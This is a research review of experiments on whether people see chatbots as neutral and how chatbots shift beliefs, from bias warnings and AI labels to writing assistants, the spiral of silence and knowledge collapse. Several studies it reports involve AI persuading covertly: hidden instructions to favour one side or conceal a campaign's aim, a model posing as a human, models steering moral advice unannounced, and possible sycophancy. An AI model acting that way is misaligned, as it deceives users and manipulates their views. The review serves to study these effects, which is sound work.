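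The participant who said that the technology knew everything had also influenced its answer. He disliked disposable tableware, and after reading that bamboo utensils were good for the environment, he asked Bing Chat for their disadvantages. Sixteen participants looked to both tools for confirmation of what they already believed. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an objective authority may take a one-sided list as support for their own view, even though they asked only for disadvantages.

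### Chatbots against a human scientist

Two experiments in Germany, published in 2026, compared people's views of chatbots and scientists more directly. Participants imagined that a friend was thinking of buying sunscreen containing nanoparticles. They then read a conversation that explained what the particles do and whether they are dangerous, and ended by recommending the sunscreen.

In the larger experiment, 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a scientist called Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. People rated the scientist as more objective, although the researchers had expected the machine heuristic to help the chatbot. They also rated the scientist as more trustworthy (an average of 5.64 out of 7, against 5.11 for the chatbot) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96).

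Presentation also affected the ratings. Some participants watched the conversation appear gradually, with signs that the other party was typing, and others saw all the text at once under headings. The researchers had predicted that the typing would seem more human and therefore less objective, but people rated the gradual version as more objective for both sources. The researchers suggest that a quick reply may seem more honest because it leaves less time to prepare something misleading. If so, the way chatbots ordinarily display text could make an answer seem more objective even if the wording stayed the same.

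In the smaller experiment, with 508 people, half saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The warning slightly lowered ratings of objectivity, but the researchers considered the effect too small to matter, and it had no significant effect on trustworthiness or credibility. More than half of the participants couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them didn't change the result. People's general attitude to chatbots was much more strongly associated with how objective they thought this one was. A warning that the chatbot tends to give the majority view, rather than one about quality, might have worked differently.

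These results count against the idea that people automatically consider machines more objective than humans. But a professor is a demanding comparison, and sunscreen isn't a political issue in Germany. On immigration, many people might suspect the professor of having a political agenda, which could give the chatbot an advantage. The participants also read someone else's conversation with the chatbot, in late 2023 and early 2024, when fewer people were used to chatbots.

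The experiments also show that perceived neutrality is hard to measure separately from trust. People who rated the chatbot as objective nearly always rated it as trustworthy too. In the smaller experiment, the two ratings correlated at about 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that perceived objectivity largely explains why people trusted the scientist more. But participants gave all the ratings in one sitting, so they may have liked one source better and marked it higher on everything.

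### AI bylines and fact-checks

Another way to isolate people's beliefs about machines is to show everyone the same article and change only the named author. In some experiments between 2018 and 2023, readers found articles less credible when they thought a machine had written them, while other experiments found the reverse or no difference. Wang and Huang's 2024 meta-analysis of many such experiments found that naming a machine as the author had a small negative effect on average. Beckmann and colleagues (2025) found that people rated arguments about vaccination as lower in quality when a label said AI had written them than when it named medical experts or when there was no label.

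Readers who find an article less credible because it has an AI byline don't necessarily think it is more biased. The byline could make an article about abortion seem less partisan but more likely to contain mistakes, and the two effects could cancel out in a single rating of credibility. Similarly, a conservative who thinks most fact-checkers are liberals may consider an AI's verdict less biased but doubt that the AI understood the claim. Researchers who study bylines and fact-check labels therefore need to ask about bias and accuracy separately, and to use topics on which readers already suspect people of taking sides.

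### Distrust of AI and distrust of the media

Surveys find that most people don't trust news from chatbots, while many interviewees think chatbots are less biased than the media. The results differ partly because non-users outnumber users and so dominate the surveys, while both interview studies left them out.

The survey and interview questions also involve different comparisons. Someone asked how much they trust chatbots may compare them with an ideal source, a doctor or a friend. The interviewees were comparing them with news organizations, which many of them already considered biased. Someone who rates chatbots 4 out of 10 for neutrality and newspapers 3 would seem sceptical of chatbots in the survey but would favour them over newspapers in the interview. The comparison with news could also explain why people in countries with little trust in the news ask chatbots to judge its reliability.

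But a different comparison can't explain everything. When the Media Insight Project asked adults to compare chatbots directly with news outlets on fairness, only 10% preferred chatbots. The interviewees who thought AI was less biased may therefore be unusual even among users, or may have been thinking only of national news. Americans also noticed a political slant in many chatbot answers when Stanford and Dartmouth researchers asked them to look for one. People who generally believe chatbots are neutral may stop believing it after seeing a clearly partisan answer, though they might well keep believing it if the bias is harder to see.

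It seems wrong to assume that most people think chatbots are neutral. Some do, and that could still be a lot of people because chatbots have so many users. The belief may be more common among regular users, teenagers and people who distrust the press.

None of these surveys measures the illusion of objectivity. A teenager who says that chatbots treat all sides fairly may know that the answers reflect somebody's choices and think those choices are good. To identify the illusion, researchers would have to ask where people think an answer comes from. They could show participants the claim that the library renovation is "a turning point for public education" and ask whether it is an established fact or the opinion of most residents, a particular person or the developer. Participants could also answer "I can't tell", which would be correct for anyone who had seen only the chatbot's answer.

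## How much weight people give to what chatbots say

Polls on whether people think chatbots are biased or fair don't show whether people change their minds after talking to one or follow its advice. To measure that influence, researchers have to compare what people believe or do with and without a chatbot.

### Three ways to measure influence

Researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them read a message or talk to a chatbot, then ask again and measure the shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one such experiment, in which people's beliefs about trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system, compared with 9 after they talked to other people. The size of a shift depends partly on where people start, since someone who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can't move up by 17.

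Researchers can also have a chatbot argue for a wrong answer and count how often people accept it. This is a good test of over-reliance, but only when the researchers know the right answer. It can't measure whether people rely too much on a chatbot that says a new library is worth the money.

The third measure, weight of advice, is the share of the distance towards the adviser that a person moves. Psychologists use it in experiments where someone makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one:

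weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a resident expects a library renovation to cost $5 million, a chatbot estimates $7 million, and the resident settles on $5.5 million. The resident moved $0.5 million across a $2 million gap, so the weight of advice is 0.5/2, or 0.25. If the chatbot had estimated $6 million and the resident had still settled on $5.5 million, the same shift would give a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

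The formula works only if the adviser takes a definite position on the same scale. If the resident rates the renovation 2 out of 7 and the chatbot sets out the case for each side, the formula has no number for the advice. The weight also doesn't show why someone changed their rating. A resident who was impressed by the chatbot's evidence and one who assumed a computer would know could both score 0.25.

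### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether perceived neutrality adds to a chatbot's influence. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for US citizens. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds, and rated it again. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

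Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The second group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
- The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side. Republicans read about progressive websites and the mainstream media, and Democrats about conservative websites and cable news.
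- The fourth group read the same warning plus some true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A photograph showed him with a politician from the other party.

In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on average. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter party warning (23% less) and by 0.86 after the longer one (28% less). The longer warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made no detectable difference. That is discouraging for companies that rely on disclaimers, although the estimate is imprecise and the warning could have reduced the effect by up to about 17%.

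To see how the warnings had changed the conversations, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, and they were no more dismissive. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. The warnings also worked on people whose mistaken belief went against their own party's usual position, so participants weren't just defending the party line.

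This is good evidence that seeming hostile reduces a chatbot's influence, but weaker evidence that seeming neutral increases it. The researchers never told anyone that ChatGPT was neutral, and most people in the control group had no strong opinion about its politics. The researchers also told no one that ChatGPT favoured their own party. If that message had made people easier to persuade than the control group, it would suggest that they want an ally more than a neutral source. The warnings also gave people a sensible reason to doubt ChatGPT's facts, since skewed training data could make its answers less accurate as well as less fair.

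### Labels that name the author

A label that only says "AI" seems to have much less effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by the language model GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some read that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author.

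The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Both differences could easily be chance, though nearly everyone believed the labels. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm opinions, and both labels described the source as an expert. No group read an unrelated message, so part of the 9.74 points may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

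Labels can affect how people rate an argument without affecting whether it persuades them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people who saw identical arguments under different labels judged them most favourably when they thought a human had written them.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found a large effect on persuasion in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They expected the machine heuristic to make an AI more persuasive than a person. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and each described a conspiracy theory they believed about the disease. Two of the three groups then debated their theories with the language model Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew that it was an AI. The other thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added typing delays and spelling mistakes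 to make this convincing.

Belief in the theory fell by 7.1 points out of 100 among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 12.9 among those who thought it was a person. It rose slightly in a control group that discussed the fire brigade. The AI therefore changed people's minds even when they knew what it was, but less than when they thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI also rated it as less neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups.

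The size of the gap is doubtful, however. The researchers removed 87 people who suspected that their human partner wasn't human, which left about 182 in that group. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would reduce the group's average fall to about 8.8 points and the gap to less than 2 points. If they had changed as much as the AI group did, the gap would be about 4 points. Participants also rated neutrality after the debate, and people who have just changed their minds may decide that the other side was fair.

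### Why the three results differ

These results make sense together if people care less about whether a source is a machine than about its aims and whose side it is on. The warning that ChatGPT favours the other party gives people that information, but a label saying that an expert AI wrote a message about student athletes doesn't. People who distrust the official account of COVID-19 might think that an AI speaks for those who promote it, and that a trainee social worker has nothing to gain.

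An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues used much the same method on conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no difference between the two labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which is that people have become warier of AI since then and pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake. Both explanations could be right.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the effect of an "AI-generated" label with the effect of also showing people the chatbot's instructions. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual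 instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and a directive to conceal its aim.

At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label alone. They learned a good deal more from the instructions, which may also have made them suspicious in a way that a simple statement of purpose wouldn't, because the instructions revealed that the campaign wanted to hide something.

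*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) seems to contradict this. Before participants talked with an AI about conspiracy theories, some were told that it would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in that group and by 10.9 among those who weren't told, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so. A warning that removed a quarter of the effect, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, would have made a difference of about 3 points and could easily have gone unnoticed.

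A better test would measure how neutral people think AI is before they talk to it, then vary both the label and what they are told about its purpose. If an AI label reduced persuasion only among people who thought AI isn't neutral, that would be much clearer evidence that perceived neutrality explains the difference.

### What happens without the arguments

Costello and colleagues mainly wanted to find out why these conversations change people's minds, so they removed possible causes one at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it and discussed it with GPT-4. In the standard version, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100. GPT-4 argued that the theory was false, which corresponds to 0 on this scale, so on average people moved about 14% of the way towards its position. Psychologists consider this a large effect for a short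 conversation, but it is a weight of advice of only about 0.14.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it supported this with analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. If people had mainly been deferring to a machine, its verdict alone should have worked nearly as well. In a second experiment, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so the back-and-forth doesn't seem essential either.

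Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with two earlier ones and found that belief fell by about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by 10.7 points.

But arguments and sources are harder to separate than these figures suggest. In the standard version, the AI made about 26 factual claims per conversation, such as that a horizontal rod held out the flag on the moon. Few people could have checked them all during the chat, and a claim like that persuades people only if they believe the AI didn't invent it. So when the researchers removed the facts, they also removed most of what participants needed to trust the AI about.

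*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) showed that good-sounding arguments can persuade people even when the conclusion is false. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

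People also followed language models more often than human advisers (83% against 65%). The human advisers were other participants who had to come up with their own arguments. The models may have argued better, so the result doesn't show that people preferred a machine as such.

The questions were deliberately difficult, and participants' initial answers in the first experiment were right only about half the time, so they had good reason to want help. People who ask a chatbot about a contested policy may have firmer opinions. But they won't get feedback either, since nobody can reveal the correct answer to whether a tax is fair. Jones and colleagues point out that some political questions are never decisively resolved.

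### Friendly chatbots and the decision to check

A chatbot's manner can affect how much people rely on it even when the information stays the same. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, including one about the year a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Its tone was either "neutral", meaning plain rather than politically impartial, or "warm", with emojis and the opening line "Amazing question!".

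When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the plain one. A person with a 50% chance of accepting the plain chatbot's mistake would have about a 67% chance of accepting the warm one's. The evidence for this difference is only moderately strong, and the warm version didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers, perhaps because some people who rejected the plain chatbot's mistake picked another wrong option.

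Participants were free to look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one page outside AI tools for every question, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check answers this way. Whether an answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. Participants rarely used the links in the chatbot's answer, which made up about 1% of the pages they opened outside AI tools. This fits the interviews in which people treated citations as reassurance without following them.

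Checking more ordinary web pages wasn't associated with more correct answers, but consulting another AI tool was. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results were misleading, so this may not apply to everyday searches. A second chatbot could be a poor check on a political question, because the leading models tend to lean the same way.

### Comparing chatbots with human deliberation

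A large shift in opinion isn't necessarily bad. Someone who changes their mind because a chatbot explained what a tax reform would cost may simply be better informed. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to judge the quality of chatbots' influence by comparing it with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again.

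One study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as climate policy, taxes, voting rules and the design of chatbots. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals with a model acting as an ordinary discussion partner, and the rest talked about travel, as a control.

About 44% of the people who discussed proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on an 11-point scale for the general political questions and 1.30 for the questions about chatbots, though part of this is people answering differently the second time. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more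 compelling and enjoyable than others.

But the chatbots didn't bring political opponents closer together. In the deliberative polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on average. The chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they didn't test this. Another reason may be that people in a deliberative poll meet their opponents, while chatbot users only hear about them.

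The comparison gives some reassurance that the models weren't pushing people in arbitrary directions, but it can't show that people moved for good reasons. The briefing materials and the chatbots may have drawn on the same expert opinion, in which case they would agree even if the experts were wrong. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the briefing has no "view from nowhere" from which to choose what to include. They also advise against training models to match the polls, since a chatbot might sometimes have better information than the poll participants did.

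### Advice on moral choices

Results on moral advice, which is closer to the original worry, are mixed so far. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided on a charitable donation after getting advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, but final donations didn't differ between the three groups. People can evidently like advice without acting on it, which wouldn't have been clear from their ratings of the advice alone.

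Other work suggests that chatbots can influence moral views. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used models with a built-in moral outlook based on either duties or consequences. The researchers measured people's moral leanings and then their support for 11 imaginary local policies, to see whether any influence carried over into politics. Pradhan and colleagues found that models steer advice towards their own choice without saying so. They also cite work by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl on how ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgement.

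These studies measure changes in behaviour or opinion rather than weight of advice. Researchers could calculate a weight for donations if the chatbot recommended an exact amount. If someone planned to give $2 but gave $4 after the chatbot recommended $10, the weight would be 0.25.

### How much comes from the arguments and how much from the source

The experiments that changed one thing at a time give a rough idea of what matters most. The table shows how much each change reduced the average shift.

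| Change | Shift without and with the change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Removing facts and reasoning (Costello and colleagues) | 10.9 to 3.8 | 65% |
| Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 to 6.3 | 50% |
| Labelling the source as AI instead of human (Ballot and colleagues) | 12.9 to 7.1 | 45%, probably too high |
| Longer warning of bias against one's own party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 1.20 to 0.86 | 28% |
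| Announcing that the AI will try to persuade (Costello and colleagues) | 10.9 to 9.1 | 17%, possibly chance |
| Adding an AI label to an unlabelled chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 to 13.1 | None |

These percentages can't be added up, because they come from experiments on different topics and because people need some trust in the source before the facts can persuade them. Still, most of a chatbot's influence here seems to come from the content of its messages. Telling people about its motives can reduce the effect by between a quarter and a half, and the fact that it is an AI usually matters little.

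These experiments may understate how much perceived neutrality matters in ordinary use. In nearly all of them, the chatbot argued openly for one side, which gave people something to argue against. Someone who reads that "the policy has real strengths and real weaknesses" may not notice that the chatbot has taken a position, and so has less reason to push back. Most of the experiments also involved a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas many people use the same one every day and may have come to rely on it.

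Weight of advice would be a good way to study this kind of answer. Researchers could ask people to rate a policy from 1 to 7 and then have a chatbot rate it 4. Some participants would see the rating with no explanation, some would read that it was the average of 100 people's ratings, and others that the developer had chosen it. If people moved further towards the unexplained 4 than towards the other two, they would be giving extra weight to an opinion because they couldn't tell whose it was.

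## Effects on people with minority views and on public debate

Persuasion studies measure a chatbot's effect on individual people. But millions of people ask the same few models questions, so small effects on each person could add up. Researchers have observed parts of the possible harms, but the largest effects have only been predicted.

| Possible harm | How it could happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
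| Worse answers | Chatbots suit common needs and views better than rare ones. | Observed with an early model, and otherwise mostly people's own reports |
| Silence | People with a minority view think they are more alone than they are, and stop voicing it. | Observed on social media, but only predicted for chatbots |
| Convergence | Many people move towards the leaning of the same few models. | Shifts in individuals observed, convergence of whole societies predicted |
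| Lost knowledge | People stop looking for anything a chatbot doesn't mention. | Predicted, mainly from simulations |

### Worse answers for people in a minority

Preference training pushes a chatbot towards answers that many raters like, and AI summaries represent minority views slightly less well than others. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked in a survey how an AI should behave. About half (49%) asked for truthfulness, but some of them wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the responses, so nearly everyone may be in a minority about something. But the responses averaged only 40 words, and people may want things they didn't think to mention, so the study can't show how badly a single style of answer serves anyone.

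In an early experiment, researchers had people talk to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and compared the experiences of different groups, including people with minority opinions (Barncard, 2024, *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter*). According to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, people who were sceptical about human-caused climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement found the conversation disappointing but were more supportive afterwards.

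The climate sceptics moved towards the scientific evidence, so their disappointment doesn't mean the chatbot should have answered differently. The same shift on Black Lives Matter is harder to judge, because much of that dispute is about values. Newer models adapt more to the user's politics, so sceptics might be less disappointed today.

### A listener that doesn't judge

Some people in a minority find chatbots fairer than the people around them. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health, and gender or sexual health. Several called chatbots unbiased, neutral or objective, often in contrast to people with prejudices about gender and sexuality. A lesbian participant from a rural, religious area, who was considering identifying as non-binary, preferred "an unbiased, non-judging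 chatbot" to a person who might be biased.

This preference can make sense even if the chatbot isn't neutral, as long as it is fairer than the neighbours. A chatbot can also be more private, and some participants might have had nobody else to ask. One hadn't yet come out when they asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation. Another said that looking for affirmation as a trans man could mean facing transphobia even within the LGBTQ community.

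Hobbs and colleagues think chatbot answers that seem neutral really suit a generic default user, often a white, straight man from a Western country. They compare chatbots to Haraway's "god trick" and cite an argument by Klipphahn-Karge and colleagues that AI repeats social biases in a "singular, flattened output" presented as having a kind of objectivity. They see signs of this in participants' complaints that chatbots gave generic advice or couldn't understand their situation. But generic advice could disappoint the default user too, so the complaints only weakly support this explanation.

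Opinions also varied within the LGBTQ+ group. A third of the 21 transgender participants felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. Some participants rejected AI for reasons unrelated to its answers, such as its effect on the environment. The sample was small, and Hobbs and colleagues asked people about their experiences without checking the advice they had received, so the survey can't show whether LGBTQ+ people get worse answers.

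### The spiral of silence

People with minority views may also say less in public. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the "spiral of silence" in the 1970s, based on her research into the 1965 West German election, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence*.

According to the theory, people who think they are in the majority speak freely, while those who think they are in the minority hold back because they fear isolation. Others then hear the minority view less often and assume it is rarer than it is, which makes its supporters even more reluctant to speak. Suppose 40 of 100 residents oppose a library renovation, but half of them say nothing. If all 60 supporters speak up, the town hears 60 voices in favour and 20 against, so opposition appears to be 25% instead of 40%.

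Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence* notes that researchers dispute whether fear of isolation is what keeps people silent, and that a hard core of people keeps speaking regardless. The majority can also fall silent. In a mathematical model described in *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020), a close-knit minority silences the majority, because anyone who voices the majority view meets more challenges than support.

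Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, found self-silencing on the discussion site Reddit, even though its users are fairly anonymous. More than 70% of people who thought their view was in the minority kept it to themselves, and this group was about half as likely to post as others. People were more willing to share minority opinions in communities they perceived as diverse.

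A chatbot could contribute to a spiral of silence if people took its answer as a sign of what most others think. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) points out that people's willingness to speak probably depends more on what they think others believe than on what others actually believe. If a chatbot leaves out the case against the library renovation, opponents might feel alone even though 40% of the town agrees with them.

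Not every reader would react this way. Readers who take the answer as fact may change their minds instead of falling silent, and those who take it as the company's opinion learn nothing from it about what their neighbours think. A chatbot could also weaken a spiral of silence by telling people that many others share their view.

Nobody seems to have tested whether using a chatbot makes people less willing to speak. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether majority opinions come to dominate among language models. They did when the models had both assigned personas and a record of earlier opinions, but opinions stayed diverse when the models had only personas. The spiral of silence theory depends on human psychology, so these results are a poor guide to what people would do.

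### Talking to a chatbot before talking to a person

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* comes closer to testing the effect on human debate. 83 participants discussed with GPT-3.5 whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot agreed with everything some participants said, opposed everything others said, and gave the rest an argument for each side. Each participant then discussed the question by text with a research assistant, who they thought was another participant. The research assistant followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards consensus.

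| Chatbot | People who changed their opinion after the chatbot | Replies to the human that expressed agreement | Replies to the human that expressed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 31% | 39% | 11% |
| Opposing | 59% | 31% | 14% |
| Agreeing | 33% | 49% | 12% |

People changed their opinions significantly more often with the opposing chatbot than with the balanced one. In the human discussion, the mix of agreement and disagreement differed significantly only between the agreeing and opposing groups. The researchers think people may have picked up the agreeing chatbot's manner. However, they analysed each reply as independent, although each person contributed about six, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

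People with an opposing chatbot did not disagree with the human less often, which they probably would have done if the chatbot had made them afraid to defend their views. But the experiment is a weak test of silencing. Everyone had to take part in the discussion and reach a consensus, while in ordinary life people can avoid the subject. Also, 42 people were on one side at the start and 37 on the other, so neither side was a small minority. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot.

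### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People may absorb a model's opinions while it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text and had hidden instructions to favour one side.

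People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the position its suggestions supported as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant's suggestions favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Even when the suggestions contradicted their view, only 30% of people noticed that they were unbalanced.

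*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026) reports similar results from two experiments with 2,582 people. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and the effect appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. People put much of the effort they would normally spend coming up with ideas into reading and judging suggestions, but they still felt in control because they could always edit the text.

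These experiments show that an assistant can change individuals' opinions, but such changes would not necessarily make opinions across a society converge. If an assistant moved everyone five points to the left, they would be just as far apart as before. The earlier evidence on convergence is mixed. Opinions converged in groups that used the Habermas Machine, but ordinary chatbot conversations left the gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged.

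### How similar the models are

Convergence is more likely if different chatbots give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Similarity between answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI produced some of the same phrases.

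Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were naturally close to zero. But answers to the same request can express different ideas and still share a subject and a form, as "time is a river" and "time is a pickpocket" do. When Schaeffer and colleagues examined such pairs, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

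The two studies also describe the answers differently. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. In a test of 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, while the rest contained many rarer comparisons. Prompts that asked for variety produced more varied answers. Neither study compared the models with people, who might also choose rivers most of the time.

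The audits of political writing found similar leanings in most leading models, though preferring the same metaphor is different from sharing a political opinion. A user who asks for one answer without requesting variety will usually get the common one.

### How rare knowledge could disappear

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated what could happen if people relied on such answers for a long time. Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The simulation works as follows:

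1. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something, and how. They can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, as if they were researching in an archive, or get a cheaper sample from an AI. The AI's samples come only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
2. The latest 100 samples form public knowledge.
3. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth. The payoff is a personal multiplier × (previous distance from the truth − new distance).
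4. People use past payoffs to estimate which kind of sample is worth more. This can protect rare knowledge, because samples from neglected tails should pay well.
5. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes existing public knowledge to be the full range. If the tails have shrunk, the new generation starts with a narrower curve.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as others, 0.22 if they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they were half price. Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its tails but didn't keep narrowing. The damage was smaller when people learned quickly from past payoffs, and minimal when the AI left out only what was more than two standard deviations from the average.

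Much therefore depends on how much AI leaves out. Removing more than 40% of the curve, as the default setting does, is a severe assumption. Peterson's test of real models gives some idea of what they omit, though the results can't be converted into standard deviations. Peterson asked four models available in early 2024, in several ways, what philosophers think human well-being depends on. Aristotle appeared 4,779 times and Ibn Sina, one of the most influential Islamic philosophers, 83 times. When the prompt asked for philosophers from a particular region, a measure of how evenly the names appeared rose from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 means all names appeared equally often. The models had information about the rarer names but seldom included it unless prompted. Peterson thinks such information is useless in practice if nobody considers it worth looking for.

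Repeated copying could make the narrowing worse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that AI answers become narrower when the documents a model retrieves contain its own earlier answers. People can add to this problem without publishing any AI text, so software that detects AI writing wouldn't catch it. For example, if a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about its list, later models may treat the article as independent support for the list. Journalists who all use Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes such articles cheaper to produce.

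People may also contribute less to public knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) examines a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people's efforts to solve their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI solves the problems instead, this contribution disappears. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has fallen by 25%. This fits the prediction but doesn't show that programmers know less, since the missing posts might have repeated existing answers. The paper also criticizes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, and points out that nobody has measured how readily people reduce their own efforts when AI becomes available.

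### Reasons opinion might not converge

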